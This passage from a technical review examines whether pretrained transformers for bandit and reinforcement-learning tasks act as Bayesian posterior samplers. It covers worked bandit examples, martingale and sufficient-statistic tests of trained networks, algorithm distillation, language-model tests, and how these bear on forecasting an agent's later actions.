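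The timing depends much less on the prior than on how much the tasks' rewards differ. If the odds of B were ten times lower, the starting log-odds would fall by $\log 10 = 2.30$, which would delay the switch by about seven pulls. If instead the payout rates were 60% and 40%, the average gain would fall to 0.081 and the switch would take 27 pulls. Misjudging a task's odds by a factor of ten therefore causes a smaller error here than misjudging the payout rates by ten percentage points. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $(\mu_B-\mu_A)^2/2\sigma^2$, so halving the difference in means quadruples the pulls needed to tell two tasks apart. At the noise level of the original experiments, two tasks that differ by 0.1 in the mean of one arm have a divergence of 0.056 per pull of that arm. If the true task had a prior of 10%, overcoming that prior would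 take about 40 such pulls.

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) derives a regret bound with the same structure. Suppose that there are $k$ possible tasks, that the agent's actions always keep the true task at least $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ away from every other in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that the network's expected reward per round is within $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ of the ideal rule's. Then its regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

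$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}$$

The first term is the regret from imperfect training, which never stops growing. The second is the regret from finding out which task is true, and it is prior doubt divided by the rate of evidence, as in $2.20/0.339$. The paper describes the two conditions as a stylised model, and a fixed $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is unrealistic for Thompson sampling, which explores less and less.

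### When the agent's choices limit its evidence

In Example 1 both arms are equally informative, so the agent learns at the same rate whatever it does. This is unusual.

*Example 2.* Arm 1 gives a reward 50% of the time in both tasks. Arm 2 gives a reward 30% of the time in A and 70% in B. The prior on B is again 10%, and B is the true task.

Arm 1 is best in A and arm 2 is best in B, but only arm 2 gives evidence about which task it is. A DPT that samples its actions pulls arm 2 with probability $b$, its current belief in B, so its average gain in log-odds is $0.339\,b$ per round. At the start this is 0.034, a tenth of the rate in Example 1. After seven rounds, the DPT favours B in only 4% of runs, compared with 65% in Example 1, and its average probability of pulling arm 2 has risen from 10% to 16%.

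An agent that takes the most likely action pulls arm 1, because A is more probable. It learns nothing from the result, so its belief stays at 10% and it keeps pulling arm 1 forever, losing 0.2 in expected reward per round. A DPT used offline follows this rule, which does no harm when the context is fixed and collected by someone else. If an operator used the same rule online, we would forecast that behaviour never changes.

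Every run of the sampling agent eventually favours B, but this can take very long. The agent waits ten rounds on average for its first pull of arm 2. If that pull fails, its belief in B drops to 4.5% and the average wait for the next pull is 22 rounds. After a second failure, it is 50 rounds. Each further failure multiplies the wait by about 7/3, while long runs of bad luck become rarer by only the same factor. Their contributions to the average therefore never shrink towards zero, and the average time until the agent favours B is infinite. A forecaster should instead report the fraction of runs that will have switched by a given round.

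Russo and Van Roy's information-theoretic analysis of Thompson sampling (2016) explains why sampling avoids the trap in general. They define the information ratio as the square of the agent's expected regret in a round, divided by the information it expects to gain about which action is best. Chen and colleagues describe this ratio as a trade-off between immediate regret and information. If the ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$, the regret over $T$ rounds, averaged over tasks from the prior, is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma\, \mathrm{H}(a^\star)\, T}$, where $\mathrm{H}(a^\star)$ is the entropy of the prior over the best action. For Thompson sampling with $K$ arms, the ratio is at most $K/2$.

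In Example 2, the sampling agent's ratio in the first round is about 0.43, below the limit of 1 for two arms. The agent that takes the most likely action has a lower expected immediate regret, 0.02 compared with 0.036, but it gains no information, so its ratio is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee for it.

The same failure can arise from the training loss. *Understanding the Training and Generalization* notes that the link to posterior sampling is specific to cross-entropy. A network that outputs a single number, such as a price, learns the posterior mean of the optimal action if trained on squared error and the posterior median if trained on absolute error. Neither output is random, so any exploration is incidental. The paper proves that in some linear-bandit and pricing problems, the ideal squared-error network's regret grows linearly with $T$ in every possible task.

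The same paper reports that this never happened in its experiments, and it attributes the difference to errors in the trained network, which act as accidental exploration. Even small errors can be enough to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose that the agent in Example 2 takes the most likely action but picks an arm at random in 10% of rounds, so that it pulls arm 2 in 5% of rounds. It needs three more results for B than against before it favours B, which takes 7.5 pulls of arm 2 on average, or 150 rounds. A forecast that the agent will never change, though correct for the ideal rule, would therefore be wrong for a slightly noisy network. Where an ideal agent would be stuck, a forecaster has to know how large the network's errors are and which actions they lead to.

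### The martingale property

Both examples assumed that B is true, but the agent gives B a probability of only 10%. What would the agent itself predict about its later behaviour?

By its own lights, a pull of arm $a$ gives reward $r$ with probability $q(r) = b\,p_B(r \mid a) + (1-b)\,p_A(r \mid a)$. If it then sees $r$, its belief in B becomes $b\,p_B(r \mid a)/q(r)$. The average of the new belief over the rewards it expects is

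$$\sum_r q(r)\, \frac{b\, p_B(r \mid a)}{q(r)} = b \sum_r p_B(r \mid a) = b$$

The expected belief after the pull equals the belief before it. The calculation works for any arm and any number of tasks, and repeating it extends the result to any number of rounds. The beliefs therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. An agent's action probabilities in a given state are a weighted sum of its beliefs, with fixed weights $\pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s)$, so they form a martingale too. Chen and colleagues prove this for every posterior sampler under their definition, and test whether it holds for trained models.

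In Example 1, the agent expects a result in favour of B with probability $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.34$. Such a result would raise its belief in B to 0.206, and the opposite result would lower it to 0.045. The agent's average updated belief is therefore $0.34 \times 0.206 + 0.66 \times 0.045$, or 0.100. If B is true, a favourable result has probability 0.7 instead, and the average is 0.158. The table extends this to later rounds.

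| Pulls | Average belief in B if B is true | Average if A is true | Average by the agent's own predictions | Standard deviation by the agent's own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.536 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.877 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.28 |

If an agent could predict that it would soon favour arm 2 more, it would already have used the evidence for that prediction to update its belief by Bayes' rule. A directional forecast, which specifies which way the average action probability will move, therefore needs knowledge the agent lacks.

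The forecaster can be uncertain about the task. If it gives B a probability $f$, it expects the agent's belief in B after one pull to be $0.158 f + 0.094(1-f)$, a change of $0.064\,(f - 0.1)$ from the agent's present belief of 0.1. The predicted drift is therefore proportional to the difference between the forecaster's belief and the agent's. It is upwards if the forecaster thinks B more likely than the agent does, and downwards if the forecaster thinks B less likely.

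An auditor often knows more than the agent does about where the operator will use it. If the operator's site resembles a task that was rare in training, the auditor can predict the direction of the drift and roughly when it will happen. An auditor who knows only the pretraining distribution and the context so far has no more information than the agent, and the best estimate of the agent's average later behaviour is its present behaviour.

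That auditor can still forecast the spread across deployments. In Example 1, the agent ends up almost certain of one task or the other. At the start, each deployment pulls arm 2 in 10% of its actions. Much later, the overall share is still 10%, but about one deployment in ten pulls arm 2 nearly all the time and the rest hardly ever do. This is a greater risk if the operator considers a thousand consecutive pulls worse than a thousand scattered ones.

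Ville's inequality, a standard result for martingales, limits this risk. By the agent's own predictions, the chance that its belief in a task ever rises from $b$ to $x$ or more is at most $b/x$. In the earlier auditing example, task R made up one in a thousand of the training tasks, so the chance that the agent ever gives R a probability of 50% or more is at most 0.2%. The auditor can rely on this figure only if tasks are as common in deployment as they were in pretraining, so it does not apply if the agent always faces R.

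The property holds for action probabilities only if the agent samples. An agent that takes the most likely action has the same beliefs, but its probability of pulling arm 2 jumps from zero to one when its belief in B passes 50%. In Example 1, this agent never pulls arm 2 in the first round. By its own predictions, there is a 5.9% chance that the first three results all favour B, in which case it would switch to arm 2. So an auditor with no outside knowledge can predict that the agent will pull arm 2 more often later, on average. The forecast therefore depends as much on whether the operator samples from the network or takes its top choice as it does on the prior.

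### Algorithm distillation

Algorithm distillation trains a network on a learner's next actions, and its forecast needs a different third step. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the ideal distilled policy by the same argument as for a DPT:

$$P(a \mid D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P_{\text{source}}(a \mid D, \tau)$$

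In this sum, the source algorithm's action probabilities in each task after the history $D$ replace the optimal policy for that task. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, but the label is misleading when $D$ is the complete history. The source algorithm chooses its actions from the history alone, without being given the task, so every term in the sum contains the same action probabilities and the task posterior drops out. Lin and colleagues likewise find that the ideal distilled model is the source algorithm itself. One can therefore forecast the model's behaviour on a task by running the source algorithm on that task. For instance, a model distilled from UCB will begin by trying every arm, including arms that are best only in rare tasks.

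The posterior matters again when the context leaves out something that the source's actions depended on. This is the normal case for learners that update weights, because training cuts long histories into pieces. To predict the next action in a piece from the middle, the network has to infer both the task and how far the training had got. Chen and colleagues call this Bayesian imitation. With $g$ for the training stage and $\pi_{\tau,g}$ for the source's policy at that stage in task $\tau$,

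$$P(a \mid D) = \sum_{\tau,\, g} P(\tau, g \mid D)\, \pi_{\tau,g}(a)$$

Some training data make the stage explicit. *Vintix* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Vintix II, uses imitated learning histories instead of real ones. A trained demonstrator performs the task while the share $\varepsilon$ of random noise in its actions falls gradually from 1 at the start of the record to 0 at the end.

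Applying a simple version of this to Example 1 shows how the forecast changes. Let the demonstrator pull a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and the best arm otherwise. A network that imitates it and has a belief $b$ in B pulls arm 2 with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + b\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

With an empty context, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the network pulls arm 2 half the time, whereas a DPT with the same prior would pull it 10% of the time. The task belief is still a martingale, so the expected belief in B stays at 10% under the network's own predictions. The expected probability of arm 2 therefore falls to 30% halfway through the schedule and to 10% at the end. Even a forecaster who knows no more than the network can predict this drift, because the stage advances whether or not the evidence favours one task. This means the action probabilities are not a martingale. If B is true,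 the probability of arm 2 instead rises from 50% towards 100%.

The exception is a source algorithm that is itself an exact posterior sampler with the right prior. Its action probabilities already form a martingale, and so do those of a perfect copy.

An ideal DPT changes its behaviour as fast as the evidence allows, whereas a distilled model changes at the pace of its source algorithm. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) observes that these algorithms update their policies gradually by gradient descent, sometimes with deliberate limits on abrupt change, and that distilled models tend to copy this slowness. In Dark Room, when a random context contained a single step onto the goal, the DPT of Lee and colleagues went straight to the goal. They attribute the distilled model's lower scores to its training, which teaches it to do better than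 its context but not necessarily as well as possible.

A trainer can change how quickly a distilled model improves by thinning out the learning histories it trains on. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode, so each step in the context covered ten steps of the source's progress, and the distilled model needed fewer episodes to learn than the source had. A forecast based on the source's original learning curve would have predicted the change in behaviour too late.

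Laskin and colleagues also tested whether a distilled model continues from the stage of learning it is shown. They filled its context with behaviour from different points in a source agent's training on held-out Dark Room tasks, from nearly random to nearly expert. The model improved on every starting policy until it was close to optimal, and it reached that level sooner when the starting policy was better. A second model, trained only on expert records, improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the behaviour it was shown. The Bayesian reading predicts this difference, since expert records contain no later stage of learning, but it doesn't obviously predict the second model's slight improvement.

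The forecast's sum must exclude the log-odds terms for interactions outside the model's context window, so the predicted belief moves back towards the prior. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, a UCB learner pulled arms 50 times, then came 50 meaningless steps with random actions and no reward, and then the same bandit resumed for another 50 pulls. A distilled model with a short window no longer had the first 50 pulls in context and explored all over again.

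### The missing test

A limited search of preprints found no study that fits a task posterior to a DPT, forecasts its later actions and scores the forecast against the actions the network then takes. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of trained networks with an ideal rule given the same context. *Understanding the Training and Generalization* plots a pretrained transformer's choices round by round next to those of the Bayes-optimal rule, and the two are close. *OMGPT* (2025), which applies the same kind of pretraining to business decisions, reports that its network "nearly matches" the optimal rule in dynamic pricing.

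These comparisons are encouraging about step 3, the map from belief to action. However, they assume a known prior and check the network's choice in a given context without predicting later contexts. In a forward simulation, a small error in one round changes which arm the agent pulls, and so changes what it learns and does in the next. The 2024 paper addresses part of this problem in training. Its method uses ordinary contexts for the first 50 of 130 training iterations, then generates two-thirds of the contexts with the current network, so that the network trains on contexts like those its own actions will produce.

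*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared forecasts from an agent's internal computations with forecasts from running the agent in a learned model of its environment. For agents that plan explicitly, the plans were much more informative than the neuron activations of other agents, and action forecasts based on plans lost less accuracy than simulation-based forecasts when the learned model was poor. A DPT has no explicit plan to read. Forecasting from its task posterior is a form of simulation, so a wrong model of the tasks would presumably make the forecast less accurate too.

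A proper test would fix the forecast from short contexts, let the network run, and score the predicted action probabilities at later rounds, for example by the logarithm of the probability given to each action the network took. The natural baseline is a forecast that the action probabilities won't change. If the test tasks come from the pretraining distribution, an ideal sampler's average action probabilities stay constant, so a posterior forecast can beat the baseline only by predicting how individual runs diverge as evidence accumulates. If the experimenter picks a task that was rare in pretraining, the forecast must also predict which way the average moves and when.

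## Do trained models behave like posterior samplers?

The equivalence between DPTs and posterior samplers is a theorem about ideal networks, but researchers also cite it as a description of trained ones. In February 2026, Dong and colleagues wrote that it had been "rigorously proved" that pretraining on optimal actions produces an implicit posterior sampler. The proof assumes an exact fit to the pretraining distribution, which no finite training run achieves. Chen and colleagues therefore tested trained networks against two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy. The networks failed almost every test, and some of those that failed earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling.

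### Sufficient statistics and the martingale property

If two contexts carry the same evidence about the task, a posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities after both. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a context $D$ depends on the arm means $\mu$ only through the factor

$$\exp\left\{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a \left(\mu_a S_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_a^2 N_a\right)\right\}$$

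Here $N_a$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ and $S_a$ is their total reward. These counts and totals are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that contains all the information in the data relevant to the task. For example, rewards of 0.2 and then 0.8 from an arm give the same evidence as two rewards of 0.5. Counts and totals are also sufficient in Bernoulli bandits, where every reward is 0 or 1. In linear bandits, a pull of one arm gives information about the others, so the summary combines data across arms into $\sum_a N_a x_a x_a^\top$ and $\sum_a S_a x_a$, where $x_a$ is the feature vector of arm $a$.

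Chen and colleagues call the resulting condition sufficient-statistic invariance. It holds only for agents that make certain assumptions about rewards. An agent can ignore the order of rewards if it assumes that each one depends only on the arm and the task, but not if it allows for arms improving over time. With normally distributed rewards, it can ignore the individual values only if it also knows the noise level. Otherwise, it would need their spread to judge how far to trust the averages.

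The martingale property needs neither assumption. Testing it requires a model that can generate its own rewards, which a DPT cannot do, so Chen and colleagues built two variants with an extra output, or head, for rewards:

- DPT′ trains on the same contexts as a DPT. Its label is the optimal action together with the reward that goes with it.
- GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in a recorded history, much as in algorithm distillation. It needs no optimal actions, but the histories have to come from a competent learner, for which Chen and colleagues used Thompson sampling.

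### How the tests work

The five-armed Gaussian bandits and ten-armed linear bandits copy the original DPT experiments, and the networks are as small as the ones used there. The Bernoulli bandits have five arms with uniformly drawn success rates.

To test sufficient-statistic invariance, Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 new tasks with one context each. They altered every context in two ways, neither of which changed any arm's count or total, and compared the network's action probabilities before and after.

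*Sorting* puts the interactions in ascending order of reward. For example, if a context contains a reward of 0.7 from arm 1, then 0.4 from arm 2, then 0.1 from arm 1, the sorted context contains 0.1 from arm 1, then 0.4 from arm 2, then 0.7 from arm 1.

*Reward replacement* keeps the order of the arms but replaces each reward with the arm's average plus random noise. The noise is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then shifted so that it adds up to zero for each arm. In the same example, arm 1 has an average of 0.4, so shifted noise of +0.4 and −0.4 would give rewards of 0.8 and 0, which still add up to 0.8. This method can't be used for Bernoulli bandits because it would produce rewards other than 0 and 1.

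An exact posterior sampler would show no difference on any context. A trained network will always show some, so Chen and colleagues tested the weaker claim that the difference for each arm averages zero over the 5,000 contexts. They did not shuffle the contexts at random because, if the original order is already random, shuffled and unshuffled contexts have the same distribution, and the average difference would be zero for any network.

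The paired Hotelling test extends the familiar t-test to several averages at once. Let $\bar Z$ be the list of average differences, leaving out one arm because the differences always add up to zero, and let $S$ be their covariance matrix. The test statistic is

$$T^2 = N\, \bar Z^\top S^{-1} \bar Z$$

With $N = 5{,}000$ and five arms, the test rejects at the 5% level when $T^2$ exceeds 9.5.

To test the martingale property, Chen and colleagues fixed one starting context for each bandit in each mode, offline and online. A separate collector generated the offline contexts, and the model itself generated the online ones. From a starting context of length $n$, the model generated 5,000 continuations of length $m$ by sampling its own predicted actions and rewards. They then used the same test to check whether the average action probabilities at the end of the continuations matched those at the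 start.

### The results

DPT, DPT′ and GDPT each failed all 56 of their tests of sufficient-statistic invariance. DPT′ also failed all 80 martingale tests, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. GDPT's two passes were among its 15 tests on Bernoulli bandits with online starting contexts. The table gives a sample that includes some of the weakest rejections.

| Model | Bandit and context | Test | p-value | Shift in standard deviations |
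|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Gaussian, offline, $n=50$ | Sorting | $2.9\times10^{-112}$ | 0.32 |
| DPT | Gaussian, offline, $n=50$ | Replacement | $7.0\times10^{-230}$ | 0.46 |
| DPT | Linear, offline, $n=100$ | Sorting | $4.9\times10^{-76}$ | 0.28 |
| DPT | Linear, online, $n=25$ | Replacement | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.08 |
| DPT′ | Gaussian, online, $n=300$, $m=200$ | Martingale | $3.8\times10^{-12}$ | 0.11 |
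| GDPT | Bernoulli, online, $n=50$, $m=100$ | Martingale | 0.099 | 0.04 |
| GDPT | Bernoulli, online, $n=100$, $m=400$ | Martingale | 0.094 | 0.04 |
| GDPT | Bernoulli, online, $n=300$, $m=200$ | Martingale | $2.0\times10^{-106}$ | 0.32 |

The last column converts the p-values to $\sqrt{T^2/N}$ and does not come from Chen and colleagues. This is the largest average shift in any weighted combination of action probabilities, measured in that combination's standard deviations, so no single arm's average probability can shift by more of its own standard deviations.

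GDPT on Bernoulli bandits comes closest to passing. From the online starting context of 50 interactions, its five p-values lie between 0.013 and 0.099. A strict correction for 15 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0033, and all five tests then pass. Eight of the 15 tests still fail, including all those from a starting context of 200 or more.

Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main reason for the failures. It was an obvious possible cause, since transformers process sequences and bandit data has no meaningful order. To test it, they rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter, by removing the position information, letting every interaction attend to every other, and averaging the results. Sorting the interactions then left the action probabilities exactly unchanged. They tried this in the Gaussian bandits, where every replacement test and every martingale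 test still rejected.

### Equal regret with different action probabilities

In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT failed both kinds of test, but its regret closely followed Thompson sampling's both online and offline. DPT′ also chose about as well as Thompson sampling offline. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching Thompson sampling's performance is not evidence of posterior sampling, which weakens the support that the original DPT experiments drew from comparing regret.

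Regret measures only how much reward an agent's choices lose, so two agents can have similar regret even when they choose arms with quite different probabilities. Suppose the two best arms have means of 0.80 and 0.79. One agent pulls each of them half the time, while another pulls the better arm 80% of the time. Over 500 rounds, their regret differs by only 1.5. Their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference matters to an auditor who wants to know how often the agent will pull a given arm, though an operator who only wants reward can ignore it.

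Chen and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between their models and Thompson sampling, and report that it stays above zero for DPT′ and GDPT on offline Gaussian bandits. Any imperfect copy of Thompson sampling would have a distance above zero, so the size of the distance matters more than the fact that it isn't zero.

### How much do the rejections show?

The results show that these networks are not exact posterior samplers with the assumed reward model. A forecaster needs to know whether they come close, and the evidence on that question is weaker than it appears from the p-values. The objections below are inferences from the published design, and Chen and colleagues did not test them.

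A p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the error. With 5,000 pairs and five arms, a shift of 0.044 standard deviations is enough for a rejection. In the first row of the table, the shift is at most 0.32 standard deviations for any arm. If sorting typically changed an arm's probability by two percentage points, the average shift would be at most 0.6 points, which would hardly affect a forecast. If it typically changed the probability by 20 points, the shift could be 6 points. The tables of p-values don't distinguish these cases. GDPT fails more clearly from longer starting contexts, perhaps because its action probabilities barely vary between continuations once it has nearly settled on an arm, which makes even a tiny bias easy to detect.

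Averaging over tasks can also hide the effect of sorting in the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits. All five arms have the same distribution of means there, and the context collector favours none of them. A network that treats the arms alike will therefore give each one an average probability of 20%, with or without sorting. For example, sorting completely changes the behaviour of an agent that always pulls the last arm in its context, because the last arm is now the one with the highest single reward. But each arm still comes last in a fifth of the contexts, so the average difference is zero and the agent passes the test.

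In these bandits, the test detects a bias towards particular arm labels that changes when the context is altered. For example, a network might give arm 3 an average probability of 20% on ordinary contexts and 21% on sorted ones. Almost any trained network will have some bias of this kind, and we can learn little from it about how the network weighs evidence. The linear bandits are more informative because each arm keeps its own features across all tasks, which removes the symmetry. The martingale tests also avoid this problem because each uses a single starting context. One counterexample is enough to refute an exact martingale, but it does not show how typical the failure is.

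The altered contexts are also unlike anything in pretraining. A sorted Bernoulli context lists all the failures before any success. With 25 of each, only one in about 126 trillion arrangements is sorted this way. In the Gaussian and linear bandits, the replacement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice the reward noise of 0.3. An ideal Bayesian would know the noise level from pretraining and ignore the extra spread. A network that had learned to give averages less weight when rewards vary widely, which is a sensible rule in general, would fail the test. Training only makes a network accurate on average over the contexts it sees, so failures on such unusual contexts are to be expected and do not show that the network handles ordinary contexts badly.

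The replication also differs from the original DPT. Lee and colleagues gave their network no position information because order usually doesn't matter, and they shuffled the contexts in all but the linear bandits. Chen and colleagues added learned positions, which make it easier for a network to learn spurious effects of order. The original would probably not pass the sorting test exactly either, because in a causal transformer each interaction can attend only to earlier ones. The rebuilt version drops this causal structure too, so it is not the original DPT.

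#### Where do the predicted rewards come from?

DPT′ has a more basic problem, because its continuations may not be what a Bayesian would predict. Chen and colleagues describe its label as the optimal action and "its associated reward". If that description is accurate, the network learns the reward an arm gives when it is the best arm, which is higher than the arm's average reward. The rewards predicted in a continuation will then tend to be too high for every arm the model tries.

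Example 2 shows the effect. There, arm 1 pays out half the time in both tasks, and arm 2 pays out 30% of the time in task A and 70% in task B. A correct prediction for arm 2 is a payout 34% of the time, which keeps the average belief in B at its prior of 0.100. But arm 2 is the best arm only in task B, so a perfect Bayesian trained like DPT′ would predict a payout 70% of the time. It pulls arm 2 with probability 0.1, and its average belief in B after one step is

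$$0.9 \times 0.100 + 0.1 \times \left(0.7 \times 0.206 + 0.3 \times 0.045\right) = 0.106$$

The error also grows with the length of the continuation. The continuation always supplies the rewards of task B, so the agent eventually becomes certain of B, and its probability of pulling arm 2 rises from 10% towards 100%. A perfect Bayesian would fail this martingale test badly, so DPT′'s 80 failures out of 80 are only weak evidence against posterior sampling.

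GDPT avoids this bias because it is trained on the rewards that actually followed each action, but it may still have a milder version of the problem. Each action and its reward form a single item in the network's input, and the reward head mirrors the action head, so the reward head seems to make its prediction without receiving the action just sampled. In the example, it would predict a payout with probability 48.4%, the average over both arms. After one step, the average belief in B would be 0.102 instead of 0.100.

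The Gaussian Thompson sampler in the original DPT experiments had a slightly wrong prior, which may also complicate GDPT's Gaussian results. If Chen and colleagues used the same sampler to produce the training histories, a perfect GDPT would copy the actions of an agent with that prior but predict rewards under the correct one, so its action probabilities would not be an exact martingale. The effect should be small after 50 or more interactions, except for arms that the model has rarely pulled, so it can't easily explain the strong rejections at $n=400$.

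The sampler that generated the Bernoulli histories uses beta distributions, the standard choice for success rates, and these can represent the uniform prior exactly. So GDPT comes closest to passing the martingale test in the setting where the test is cleanest, which suggests that part of the failure elsewhere comes from the design of the tests. Test design doesn't explain all of it, because GDPT still fails decisively on Bernoulli bandits from longer contexts.

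### The martingale test on language models

Chen and colleagues adapted the martingale test from work on language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, asked whether a language model that reads a list of data points and predicts the next one is doing Bayesian inference. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to fill in the remaining 50 outcomes. The patients' order is arbitrary, so the prediction for patient 51 should be the same as for patient 100:

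$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

If the model's predictions change on average as it processes outcomes it generated itself, it is acting as if it had learned something when there was nothing to learn. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models read simulated coin flips, normally distributed numbers, or short text records of a symptom and a disease, then generated many continuations. One check compared the average of the generated values at different distances from the real data. Another tested whether the correlation between generated values depended on how far apart they were. The researchers counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the range they got by applying the same procedure to an ordinary Bayesian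 model.

With 50 coin flips in the context and 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range, but GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. For normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting even on short continuations, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the text records. On coin flips, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, may be responsible.

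A third check measured how fast uncertainty shrinks as the model reads more data. In a Bayesian model, the spread of estimates across continuations should fall at a known rate. It fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with little data. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues looked mainly at short continuations and removed outliers because they expected some failure on long ones. If a model has a small chance $p$ of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, its chance of departing at least once in $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p = 1\%$, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The same accumulating risk limits any forecast that runs a model forward on its own predictions.

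Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is too strong if it covers every possible Bayesian model, because the equation above assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant, which is rarely true of text. A Bayesian reader who thought that the coin might change halfway through could reasonably make different predictions for the next flip and the hundredth. The version that Chen and colleagues apply to actions does not depend on this assumption, so in principle it is a fairer test. Falck and colleagues also tested only models from 2023 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

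### A rule between averaging and sampling

Trained networks may follow a rule other than exact posterior sampling. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* compared its networks with exact Bayesian rules on problems with only four possible tasks, where the posterior is easy to compute. The rules include posterior sampling, posterior averaging (which plays the posterior mean of the optimal action), and the posterior median.

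On bandits with 20 arms, the network had lower regret than posterior sampling over 100 rounds. Most of the difference came early, when the sampler was still trying arms that the network avoided. On linear bandits, where an action is a point in a plane, the network had lower regret than posterior averaging, which approached the best action more slowly. The paper concludes that the network had learned a rule greedier than posterior sampling but more exploratory than posterior averaging.

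A trained network can beat the posterior sampler because posterior sampling does not maximise total reward and often explores more than is worthwhile over a short run. The paper gives this as one reason its networks had lower regret than standard algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling within 100 rounds. The other reason it gives is that the networks had learned the prior.

Extra greed matters for forecasting, though, and one way a network can be too greedy is by being overconfident. Suppose a network's posterior for task B should be 10%, but it acts as if the log-odds were twice as far from zero. It then takes B's best action only 1.2% of the time. If its tasks follow the pretraining distribution, about 10% of deployments are in task B, and in those the network will settle on B's best action once it has enough evidence. The average probability of that action therefore rises from 1.2%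 to about 10%, whereas a forecaster who assumed the network was an exact posterior sampler would expect no change. An auditor could measure this overconfidence on short contexts and correct the forecast for it.

The same paper compared its networks' actions with those of the ideal rule for their training loss, over 10,000 decisions per problem. The gaps widened as the number of possible tasks grew. In dynamic pricing, increasing the network from four layers to eight and then to twelve improved its reward each time. Chen and colleagues' networks all had four layers, so larger ones might come closer to posterior sampling, although higher reward alone would not prove that they had.

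#### Training on the network's own histories

*Understanding the Training and Generalization* also analyses its method of mixing the network's own histories into the later part of training, which reduces the mismatch between training and online use. Let $\kappa$ be the share of contexts that still come from the fixed collector. The paper's bound on the loss in deployment includes the term

$$\kappa\, T\, W(\text{collector}, \text{final network}) + (1-\kappa)\, T\, W(\text{earlier network}, \text{final network})$$

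where $T$ is the number of rounds and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how different the histories from two policies are. An earlier version of the network usually resembles the final one more than the collector does, so a smaller $\kappa$ tightens the bound. The cost is computing time, because the network has to generate the contexts.

Training a model on data it produces can be unstable, since each update changes the data for the next one. The paper argues that a flexible enough network should avoid this instability here. Training on its own histories changes which contexts the network learns to handle well, but not the right answer in any of them.

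In the experiments, the mixture lowered regret in linear bandits and in the newsvendor problem, where a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing demand. It also lowered regret for Lee and colleagues' DPT architecture on 20-armed bandits. Shares of 10%, 33% and 66% from the fixed collector worked about equally well, but 90% was worse. The choice of collector made little difference to the final result.

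Chen and colleagues did not train any of their models this way. Their DPT and DPT′ learned from random pulls in the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, so every online context was somewhat unfamiliar. GDPT learned from Thompson sampling histories, which look much more like the ones it produces itself, and it had the best martingale results. This is consistent with some of the failures coming from unfamiliar contexts, although GDPT also differs from DPT′ in how it learns to predict rewards. Repeating the tests on a DPT before and after training it on its own histories would check this directly. Such histories satisfy the compliance condition as long as the network sees the whole record.

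## When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

For a DPT to learn about its task from rewards and transitions alone, its training contexts must be compliant, meaning that whoever collected them had no hidden knowledge of the task. Many natural sources of data break this condition. A human demonstrator, for example, usually knows the task, so the demonstrator's actions are evidence about it, and a network trained on such contexts learns to use that evidence. Online, the agent fills the context with its own actions and treats them as if an informed demonstrator had chosen them, so it counts its own guesses as evidence about the task.

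*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days, even when they can't see the ice. A self-driving car that learns from records of their driving, but doesn't have the forecast, may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

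### Two arms without rewards

Suppose that one of two arms is better, that each is equally likely to be the better one, and that nobody sees any rewards. In the training contexts, demonstrators who know which arm is better pick it with probability 0.8. One pull of the left arm therefore raises the belief that it is better from 0.5 to 0.8, which is correct if a demonstrator made the pull. Online, the DPT makes its first pull at random, but if it pulls the left arm, its belief that this arm is better still rises to 0.8.

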